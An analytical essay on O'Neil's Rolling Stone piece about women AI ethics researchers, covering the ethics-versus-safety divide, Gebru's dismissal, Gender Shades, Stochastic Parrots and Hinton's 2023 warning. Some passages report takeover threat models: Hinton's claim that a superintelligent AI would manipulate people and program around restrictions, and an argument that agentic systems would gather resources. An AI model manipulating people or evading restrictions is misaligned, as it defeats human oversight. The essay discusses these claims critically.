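# "These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI": who warned first, and what follows from it

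## The article, the people in it and the dispute it entered

*These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), by Lorena O'Neil in the American magazine Rolling Stone, profiles five women who had spent years studying how automated systems harm people. O'Neil contrasts their work with a warning about machines more intelligent than humans, given in May 2023 by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists in artificial intelligence. She argues that the women spoke first, and that people with power did not listen but should now. The article was online by 13 August, when Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, linked to it under the headline *These Women Warned Of AI's Dangers And Risks Long Before ChatGPT*. Rolling Stone India (2023) ran the full text a day later as *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI*.

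### The article and the people in it

O'Neil begins with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who grew up in Ethiopia, studied electrical engineering at Stanford and took a doctorate in computer vision. Gebru joined Google in 2018 (*Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, Communications of the ACM) and co-led the Ethical AI team with its founder, Margaret Mitchell, who described hiring her when testifying to the US Senate Judiciary Committee (Mitchell, 2024). With colleagues, Gebru wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text and now underlie chatbots and agents. Google forced her out in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported, though the company maintained that she had resigned.

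The article then turns to May 2023, when Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, had just left Google and publicly warned about the technology he had helped create. Many call him a "godfather of AI", a label that Goudarzi (2023) repeats in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. O'Neil places him among the "AI Doomers", her name for the executives and researchers who speak of extinction, more than 350 of whom signed a one-sentence statement that month. They are concerned about existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. O'Neil asks, "How would that risk have changed if we'd listened to Gebru?" and answers with a list of present harms, meaning harms that AI systems already cause. These include biased outputs and the trauma of content moderators in Kenya, some of whom take home as little as $1.32 an hour.

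O'Neil next introduces Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who tests how software reads faces and leads the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that studies harms from such systems. O'Neil links this work to arrests in Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams and, three years later, Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after false face matches. On the night Gebru announced her dismissal on Twitter, Safiya Noble, who did not know her, wrote to ask whether she was all right. Noble had worked in advertising before she took a doctorate in library and information science, and in 2018 she published *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book about racism in search engines.

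Hinton then tells Rolling Stone that he considers machines replacing humans a graver threat than bias, although he thinks bias needs urgent attention too. O'Neil replies that the effect of racism and sexism on real people "is an existential concern". A false arrest can threaten one person's existence by wrecking their life, but existential risk in the technical sense concerns the survival or future of everybody. She challenges Hinton's ranking without addressing his reason for it.

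Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's ethics team until Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and the team disappeared. In February 2023 she founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that recruits members of the public to look for faults in AI systems. She tells O'Neil that the people who fear extinction are mostly rich, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, and so they look for the world's biggest problems elsewhere. This may well explain why some people worry about one danger and overlook another, but it cannot settle whether the danger they worry about is real. The last of the five, Seeta Peña Gangadharan, studies exclusion. She is a professor at the London School of Economics and co-founder of Our Data Bodies, a group that examines what data collection does to vulnerable people. A colleague of hers interviewed an older Black woman in Los Angeles whom a housing system kept rejecting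 because of her "vulnerability index" score, until she cornered a city official at a public event.

Toward the end of the article, O'Neil writes that all five women had called for regulation for years, while the White House had just settled for voluntary commitments from AI companies and OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law. She describes what the women built instead, above all the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after her time at Google and where refugee advocates and labour organisers work beside computer scientists. She attributes to all five the message that AI is not magic, that LLMs are not sentient and will not become so, and that the problems are already here, and she ends with the line "This time, let's listen."

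### Two research communities

O'Neil's contrast between Hinton and the five women matches a division between two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics researchers study the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing serious harm, and many are motivated by existential risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. It traces AI safety to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good. According to the paper, when a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective,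 while ethics researchers tend to look for an old inequality that the system has reproduced at scale.

The two communities also differ over evidence. In AI ethics, the strongest evidence comes from systems already in use: error rates for different groups, records of who lost a benefit or a job, and testimony from the people affected. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. They found that facial recognition, racial disparity and the lack of any recourse against automated decisions appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers. So did participatory methods, in which the people a system affects take part in the research. Only the safety papers discussed catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors in models or what the world might look like after artificial general intelligence arrives.

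Safety researchers cannot wait for the harm they fear most to happen, so they have to predict it by argument. Harding and Kirk-Giannini set out the usual argument in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). As systems become more capable, they will also become more agentic, meaning better able to take long sequences of actions towards a goal without supervision. Their goals are then likely to conflict with human flourishing, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources. The concrete evidence comes from experiments in which a system learned to pursue a flawed reward or the wrong goal. The argument does not require a machine to be sentient, so the article's assurance that LLMs never will be does not answer it.

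*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) quotes a researcher who described safety people as trying to "front-run against hypothetical harms", or against harms that seem very likely but have not yet appeared. The safety community developed its standards of proof in unusual places, including forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues observed the community in these settings for a 2024 ethnography, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), and noted how heavily it relied on trust and reputation.

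These habits lead to two ideas of urgency. Ethics researchers see a harm as urgent because people are already suffering it and every month of delay adds victims. Safety researchers can also see a harm as urgent because it would be irreversible, so the work has to come before the evidence is complete. Ethics researchers can therefore object that safety researchers put conjecture ahead of documented injury, while safety researchers can object that the proof they are asked for would arrive too late.

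Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged from the tension between AI ethics and AI safety, and only 32 papers as openly hostile. Most of the disengaged papers simply don't mention the tension, since a paper on fairness in lending has little reason to discuss rogue agents. Hostility was more common in ethics papers (1.48 percent) than in safety papers (0.34 percent). Roytburg and Miller, who mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers, found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Their data also show some overlap, because 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both fields.

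The boundary of AI safety is in dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a wide conception, which includes any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, from a narrow one that covers only catastrophe from future systems. They cite work by Buolamwini, Gebru and Noble as research that clearly belongs to the field under the wide conception but that safety researchers often treat as marginal. Someone who holds the narrow conception would not count a paper on face recognition as an early warning about AI safety.

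### The pause letter and the reply

The dispute was public months before O'Neil wrote. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The letter is dated 22 March. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a page from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

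The letter asked about propaganda, the automation of jobs, and whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It said that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause, and that developers and outside experts should use the time to agree on safety protocols that independent auditors could check. Beyond the pause, it called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks to identify synthetic media, and liability for harm that AI causes.

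The drafters cited twelve works in a footnote to support their opening claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. The footnote listed them alphabetically, so *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper on LLMs that had led to Gebru's exit from Google, came first, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came second.

Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, answered the letter on 31 March with their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which DAIR published. They wrote in its summary that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present and come from the people and corporations who deploy it. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, and noted that they had proposed it themselves in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these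 proposals, in a passage that Fox Business quotes in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

They objected first that the letter's talk of a coming utopia or apocalypse was a dangerous distraction, and they linked such talk to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Their second objection was that talk of "digital minds" shifted blame from the builders to the systems. The paragraph that Axbom (2023) shared the same day ends, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." In testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Bender traced the mistake to people using their own understanding to make sense of what a system produces. If they forget their own part in it, they can end up worrying about "fantasy scenarios" instead of real harms.

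The four warned about the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands, rather than about digital minds. PC Gamer reproduces their list in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The four also rejected the letter's premise that society must "adapt" to what is coming. They saw the race to build larger systems as a series of decisions that companies make for profit and could make differently.

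The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that citing someone claims their support only for the sentence in question, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Mitchell was not persuaded, telling the agency, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, took a third position. She had argued that existing AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. In her view, present harms and existential risk are much harder to separate than either the institute or its critics suggested.

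The two documents are closer on remedies than their tone suggests. Both sides wanted binding rules and a way to tell synthetic media from real. But the institute left the people who label data and the people whose work companies copy out of its list of remedies, and the four did not ask for a pause in their reply. The institute cited the earlier research in its first footnote, but the four objected that the drafters had used it to support a fear the four did not share.

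Some people close to AI ethics refused to choose between present harms and uncertain future hazards. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, quoted a working group's view that both "warrant urgent attention", VentureBeat reported.

### Earlier in time, higher in importance

O'Neil argues that women researchers warned of AI's dangers years before Hinton did, and that the industry, the press and policymakers sidelined them. She concludes that the women and the harms they named deserve more weight now. Her case can be called the priority-of-warnings argument, though she does not use that label.

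Others had made the same point before her. On 8 May 2023 sixteen women and nonbinary experts, including Gebru and Noble, objected to the coverage of Hinton in an open letter, which Free Press announced in *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023). Members of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, claimed precedence for their whole field, writing that their research "has long anticipated harmful impacts of AI systems".

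"Priority" can mean coming earlier or being more important. The argument starts with who warned first, which publication dates can settle. It ends with a judgement about where attention, money and law-making should go, which dates alone cannot settle. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, nine years before Hinton's warning, but few of O'Neil's subjects would accept that this gives his worries a stronger claim than anything first documented in 2018.

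The article's conclusion needs some other support, and the article offers several kinds that O'Neil does not separate. One is that people whose warnings came true have earned trust. That is a good reason to believe Buolamwini about the next face-recognition system, but a weaker reason to believe her about superintelligence, a subject on which Hinton's record of building neural networks may not count for much either. Another is that if decision-makers ignored the women because of who they were, the current ranking of risks reflects that bias and needs revising, whoever spoke first. O'Neil also asks how "that risk" would have changed, which raises the possibility that companies that had listened to Gebru would now be building less dangerous systems of every kind, but she does not develop the idea. Her closing pages rely on a simpler premise, that harms already happening matter more than harms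 that may come. If that is right, the conclusion holds regardless of who warned first.

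## The early warnings, 2009 to 2021, and how they have held up

If researchers earn trust when their warnings come true, they earn it for the specific things they predicted. The original publications state those predictions more precisely than O'Neil's article does, and some of the predictions have held up much better than others.

### Noble's searches

Safiya Noble began to distrust Google in 2009, when she was a doctoral student at the University of Illinois and the company was bringing giant scanners into libraries to digitise books. In Rolling Stone India's text, she also recalls typing "Black girls" into the search engine to find activities for her daughter and nieces, and getting results filled with racist pornography.

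*Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) grew out of that search. Noble examined Google's results for phrases about women and minorities and interpreted them in light of the history of racist and sexist stereotypes. She argued that Google is an advertising company whose commercial interests shape its rankings, and that the public wrongly takes those rankings as neutral. A close reading of selected searches can show that a harm exists and suggest a cause, but it can't show how often the harm occurs. Google later cleaned up the results for "Black girls", but Noble's larger claim was that such fixes leave the cause in place.

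Recent searches give her some support. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, followed up a Reddit user's complaint about AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google places above its search results. When they typed "I'm alone with an African", the system suggested locking the door and calling the emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice about people from India and other countries. The wording resembles a stock reply to someone who fears an attacker, although the searcher had mentioned only where the other person came from. Two journalists' test searches cannot show how common such answers are, but the fault is the kind Noble described, and it appeared in the same company's main product more than a decade after her first searches.

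### "Gender Shades" and the arrests in Detroit

Buolamwini came to her subject while building a mirror that would project a celebrity's features onto the viewer's face. The software detected her own face only when she put on a white Halloween mask. Gebru, then at Microsoft, helped her turn the problem into a study.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, first checked two standard collections of face photographs. People with lighter skin made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of the other, so a product could score well on either while failing on darker-skinned women. The two researchers therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three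 commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female, and recorded how often each program was wrong:

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

O'Neil quotes error rates of 34.7 percent and 0.8 percent, which come from different products. The study's abstract also pairs them, as the highest error rate in each group. The pairing doesn't exaggerate the gap, because the gap within IBM's results alone is slightly wider.

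To check whether poor photographs from African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and showed the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women there and made no mistakes on anyone else. They cautioned that skin color itself might not be the cause, since darker skin might go together with facial geometry or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

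The companies responded, and when Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, they found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5 percent at Microsoft, 4.1 percent at Face++ and 17 percent at IBM (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). Amazon's system, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4 percent for the same group.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender. They did not test face recognition, which searches for a matching identity and is what police use when making arrests. To connect their results to policing, they relied on earlier work, including a 2012 study that had found face recognition systems used by US police less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. Others had already warned about police use, and Buolamwini and Gebru credited a 2016 investigation that had called for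 accuracy tests by race. But they described the danger precisely, writing that someone could be "wrongfully accused of a crime" after software confidently picked the wrong person from security footage.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after software matched a still from a shop's security camera to his driving licence photograph. A month earlier the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, though the gap varied greatly between algorithms.

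Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024. The city paid $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking. The charges were dismissed, and she sued for wrongful arrest. Better algorithms make false matches rarer, but when one occurs, an officer who treats it as proof will still arrest the wrong person. Buolamwini told O'Neil much the same, blaming "an overreliance on technical systems".

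After describing face recognition at American airports, O'Neil writes that the European Union had "already" banned this type of public use, but in August 2023 it had not. The European Parliament had voted for a ban that June, but negotiations over the AI Act were still under way. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its prohibitions applied from February 2025. They restrict live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions, and do not cover checking a traveller's face against their own passport.

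### Gebru's departure from Google

By 2020 Gebru was studying language models at Google, which used them in its search engine. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, had encouraged her to think about the models' possible downsides. She wrote a paper on those downsides with six others, including Bender and Mitchell. In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google staff. Kacholia gave the objections to Gebru's manager with instructions to read them aloud but not forward them.

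On 1 December Gebru told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had made sure that her team could cope. She also sent an angry email to a list of women colleagues, telling them that their work on diversity documents "doesn't make a difference". Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree and that Gebru's employment would end sooner than she had proposed. Kacholia cited the email to colleagues as conduct unfit for a manager.

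Dean gave Google's account in a message to staff, writing that Gebru had resigned (Platformer, *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*). He added that reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper a day before its deadline, and that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru answered in a statement, "I hadn't resigned" (Information Age, *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*). In an email to colleagues, she wrote that she had warned the company's public relations and policy staff before writing the paper and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review (MIT Technology Review, *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*).

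Neither side disputes that Gebru set conditions. She had offered to leave later, on certain terms, but Google chose the date and cited her conduct as a reason, so "dismissed" is the better word. Google's motive is harder to establish. Simonite found that many AI researchers who read the paper thought it neither controversial nor remarkable. Gebru blamed a combination of racism, sexism and censorship, and told MIT Technology Review she doubted the paper was the only cause.

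By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 others had signed a petition that called Gebru's dismissal "unprecedented research censorship". Hinton made no public comment. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had used a script to search her work email for notes on discrimination, and accused her of taking confidential documents. Dean later apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit, and Google said it would start grading executives on diversity goals, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried.

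### What "Stochastic Parrots" got right and wrong

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) was published that March with four names on it. Mitchell appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In slides for a talk, also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) named the missing three as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

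The paper begins with energy use, taking its figures from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and others. They estimated that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. Dean's complaint about efficiency had some merit. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, calculated that the estimate was 88 times too high for the search Google had actually run.

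Total consumption still grew. All data centres together used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, Enlit World reported in April 2026, citing International Energy Agency figures. In November the agency projected 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable. So Bender and colleagues were right about the direction but relied on a poor number to show it. They also saw that running a model might in the long run cost much more than training it. They made a separate complaint about fairness, asking why people in the Maldives should bear the environmental harm of English-language models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Gebru still makes the environmental case, and told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that the data centres are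 not really necessary.

Their second concern was undocumented training data. Google trained BERT (2018) on 16 gigabytes of text, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on 570 gigabytes. Bender and colleagues wrote that developers were accumulating a "documentation debt", because collections of that size are too large to document afterwards. They proposed that developers gather only as much text as they could document. The leading companies instead gathered more than that, and in its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI declined to explain how it had assembled the training data.

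Noble's suspicions about the library scanners illustrate the problem. She believes that Google later used the scanned books to train its chatbot Bard. When O'Neil asked, a spokesperson said that Google's models learn from "data from the open web", while the company's report on the model behind Bard lists books as one type of data. Neither statement confirms or refutes Noble's theory, and outsiders cannot test it. Since August 2025, European law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, a weak version of what the paper proposed.

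The evidence on bias was already strong in 2021. Researchers had asked GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, to complete the words "the Black man worked as", and it produced "a pimp for 15 years". Bender and colleagues traced such output to the training data. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67 percent of American Reddit users were men. Filtering the data could make the bias worse. One widely used dataset excluded any page containing one of about 400 banned words, including "twink", and so lost pages that gay people had written about themselves.

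Dean objected that the paper overlooked new methods for reducing bias. Those methods made crude completions rarer, but a 2024 study in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that much of the prejudice remained. Hofmann's team gave models the same statements in African American English and in standard American English and asked for judgements about the speaker. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in invented criminal cases, more often chose conviction and the death penalty for them. Training on human feedback had suppressed openly racist statements without removing this pattern. The study predates the current models, but Google's advice about being alone with an African is from August 2026. That same month, Gebru repeated the original diagnosis in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), saying that the internet "represents hegemonic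 views".

Bender and colleagues were most clearly right about readers. They argued that people understand language by imagining a speaker with beliefs and intentions, even when there is none, and would therefore trust fluent text without good reason. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared that LaMDA, the company's chatbot, was a person. Gebru and Mitchell responded that this was "exactly what we had warned would happen", in a piece quoted in AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022). The paper also mentioned services that would write students' term papers, and within two years students were using chatbots to write them.

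The account of language models themselves is the part of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that has held up worst. Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning. They argued that a model trained only on text has access only to the form of language, and that it passes tests of understanding by exploiting accidental clues in the questions, while human readers supply whatever sense its output seems to have.

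In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, saw a completely new construction in it. Accidental clues cannot lead a system to a proof that nobody had written. A sympathetic reader cannot have supplied the proof's meaning either, because Lean applies fixed rules and rejects any text that merely resembles a proof.

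The paper dealt with systems trained only to predict text, while those of 2026 also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. That is a fair defence of what it said about GPT-3, but it means that "stochastic parrot" no longer describes the leading systems. Neither does "spicy autocorrect", the name that Chowdhury and her colleagues gave LLMs in 2023. A narrower part of the claim survives, because a proof is not evidence that a system means to tell anyone anything, or that anybody is accountable for what it produces. Gebru's view has changed little. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) she describes the systems as faulty and unreliable, and doubts that they threaten humanity's existence. They may well be unreliable when used for search and still be able to prove theorems.

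In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), Bender and colleagues urged the field to back off from building ever larger models, and asked whether success on language tests had led it "down the garden path". Scale was only one reason for the progress that followed, but researchers who had taken this advice in 2021 would have given up one of the most productive lines of work in the history of computing. The paper's point about opportunity cost is harder to judge, because nobody spent comparable sums on small, carefully chosen datasets or on languages with little text online.

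### Chowdhury and the Twitter studies

Chowdhury spoke out against Google's treatment of Gebru that winter and joined Twitter in 2021. Her ethics team first studied, among other things, the program that cropped pictures for previews by predicting where people would look first. Users had complained in 2020 that it favoured white faces. Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra of Twitter tested it on pairs of photographs and found that it favoured white women over Black women by 7 percentage points relative to an even split. Between white and Black men the difference was 2 points. These gaps are far smaller than those in "Gender Shades", a contrast missing from O'Neil's summary. Twitter nevertheless accepted the criticism and largely stopped cropping pictures automatically.

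O'Neil then writes that Chowdhury and her team "ran" a randomised experiment from 1 April to 15 August 2020. They cannot have, because by her own account Chowdhury arrived the following spring. Researchers analysed tweets from those dates, but Twitter had set up the experiment in 2016, when it began withholding its ranking algorithm from a random group of users, who saw posts in chronological order instead. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues compared this group with other users in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). Chowdhury was not a co-author, though she helped present the results when Twitter released them that October.

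The findings are sound. A score of zero meant that ranking left a party's reach unchanged, and 100 percent meant that ranking doubled it. Canada's Conservatives scored 167 percent and its Liberals 43 percent, while in Britain the Conservatives scored 176 percent and Labour 112 percent. The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. Huszár and colleagues could not say why, but a ranking system that promotes whatever users respond to might favour one side without anyone at the company intending it.

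Both studies depended on access that only Twitter could give, and Musk eliminated Chowdhury's team the year after the studies came out. She had already tried a method that relied less on employees. In August 2021, Twitter offered prizes to outsiders who could find further harms in the cropping program. In August 2023, the month O'Neil's article appeared, Chowdhury's nonprofit helped run a hackathon, supported by the White House, where thousands of people looked for faults in eight companies' language models.

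## May to August 2023: Hinton's warning and the argument against its reception

Hinton was working at Google when the company dismissed Gebru and Mitchell, and he stayed for two more years. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had resigned to speak freely about the dangers of AI. According to Metz (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, Hinton had thought that neural networks, the kind of system he helped to invent, handled language less well than people do. He changed his mind in 2022, when much larger models made him suspect that what happens inside them is "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain". He worried about a takeover by machines. He also expected AI to affect jobs on a large scale and feared that people would no longer know "what is true anymore", according to Startup Daily's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton pulls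 the pin with Google* (2023).

### The CNN interview

The next day Hinton appeared on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023). He said that a system much more intelligent than people would have learned from them how to manipulate, and could use that skill to make them do what it wants. It could also program, he said, so it would find ways around their restrictions. Tapper then asked whether Hinton wished he had supported earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru, whom Tapper took for a man.

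Hinton told him that Gebru is a woman. According to the network's rush transcript, he also said that the whistleblowers had "rather different concerns from mine", that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious as the idea of these things" becoming more intelligent than us and taking over.

Tapper had asked about support for colleagues, and Hinton mostly answered by ranking dangers. Someone can consider bias a lesser threat than AI takeover and still think that Google should not have forced out a researcher who wrote about bias. O'Neil quotes the ranking but leaves out Hinton's phrase "rather different concerns", which matters most in judging whether he was repeating Gebru's warning. A moment later, Hinton said that he wanted to "blow the whistle" himself. He also said that technology companies were the most likely to see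 how to keep AI under control, whereas Gebru and Mitchell had drawn the opposite lesson from working at Google.

### Objections within a week

Meredith Whittaker had organised Google employees against a Pentagon contract for drone software. She says the company forced her out in 2019, while Google maintains she chose to leave. By 2023 she was president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Thalen's *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out* quotes her tweet that it was women "who rang the AI alarm years ago" and suffered retaliation for it.

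In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that week, Whittaker called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said she had not seen him support her, Gebru or Mitchell when they were taking risks. She said leaving first may be easier, but employees who stay can collectively refuse to do the work. She also said the earliest and most specific concerns had generally come from women, particularly women of colour, and found it notable "who seems easy to ignore".

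Whittaker suggested that Hinton, as an investor in AI start-ups, feared mainly for his own position and business. His investments are poor evidence of that, because one of them was in Cohere, a developer of language models whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, thought talk of an extinction-level event was harmful (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*).

Mitchell told O'Brien she was upset that Hinton had stayed silent during a decade in a position of power, especially after Gebru's dismissal. She said he was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". Startup Daily carried another comment, in which she said that short-term profit had "gagged" the best-qualified researchers. That would help explain Hinton's silence too, because he had waited until he left Google to criticise the industry.

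On 5 May Samara Linton made the complaint in a headline, "Black Women Said It First", in People of Color in Tech's *AI ‘Godfather’ Warns Of Better Form Of Intelligence As He Quits Google* (2023). In The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, asked whose needs came first in the discussion of risks. By 8 May, when Gebru, Noble and others published their open letter, critics had made most of the case that O'Neil would make in August.

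### The extinction statement and Hinton's reply

Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He told CNN that China would not stop if America did, and told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", as Fortune (2023) reported. On 30 May he signed a less specific statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

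The statement does not mention present harms, though the press release called it crucial to address them. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers wrote that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. So the people O'Neil describes as powerful men with the world's attention also believed they had trouble being heard.

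Hinton chose his words more carefully when O'Neil asked whether he stood by his answer on CNN. In Rolling Stone India's text, he keeps his ranking but adds that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". He explains that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google and kept quiet about her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. That is a reason not to take sides on whether she had resigned, but he could still have objected to Google telling her to withdraw a paper or remove the names of Google employees from it, which nobody disputed.

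Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, resigned in April 2021. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) report in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* that both women considered him an ally, though his official reason for leaving was to pursue other opportunities.

### The argument in steps

The case that O'Neil and the critics of May 2023 made against Hinton's reception rests on three premises:

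1. Women who studied AI warned of its dangers years before Hinton did.
2. Companies, journalists and politicians sidelined them, while Hinton won acclaim.
3. The difference lay in who was speaking, and not in the evidence.

Readers might draw any of four conclusions:

4. The women deserve credit for the warning.
5. Their judgement deserves more trust than it has had.
6. Present harms should come before the risk of takeover.
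7. Warnings of takeover deserve less belief.

O'Neil states that the women warned first and that people with power passed them over. She implies but never states that Hinton won attention because of who he is, by setting his front page beside Gebru's dismissal. Whittaker made that claim outright. When O'Neil closes with an appeal to listen, she is asking for both credit and trust.

She is less direct about how to rank the risks. She wants readers to take present harms "seriously today", which Hinton also wanted, and only her tone suggests that they should come first. She uses words such as "hypothetical" and "SkyNet" and relies on the women's view that language models will never be sentient, rather than arguing that a takeover is unlikely.

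### Whether it was the same warning

One user whom Thalen quotes wrote that Hinton's concerns were "the very same" ones for which Google had silenced Gebru. This is close to true of some of his concerns. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had written in 2021 that readers would trust fluent synthetic text without good reason, and Hinton's fear in 2023 that people would lose track of what is true is much the same. O'Neil credits Gebru with foreseeing a race between companies to build larger models, which Hinton also came to fear.

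The women warned about misinformation and the conduct of companies before Hinton did. They also warned about discrimination and exploited labour, which were not his subject. Gebru rejects the idea of an AI takeover and did not warn of one, but other people did so before Hinton.

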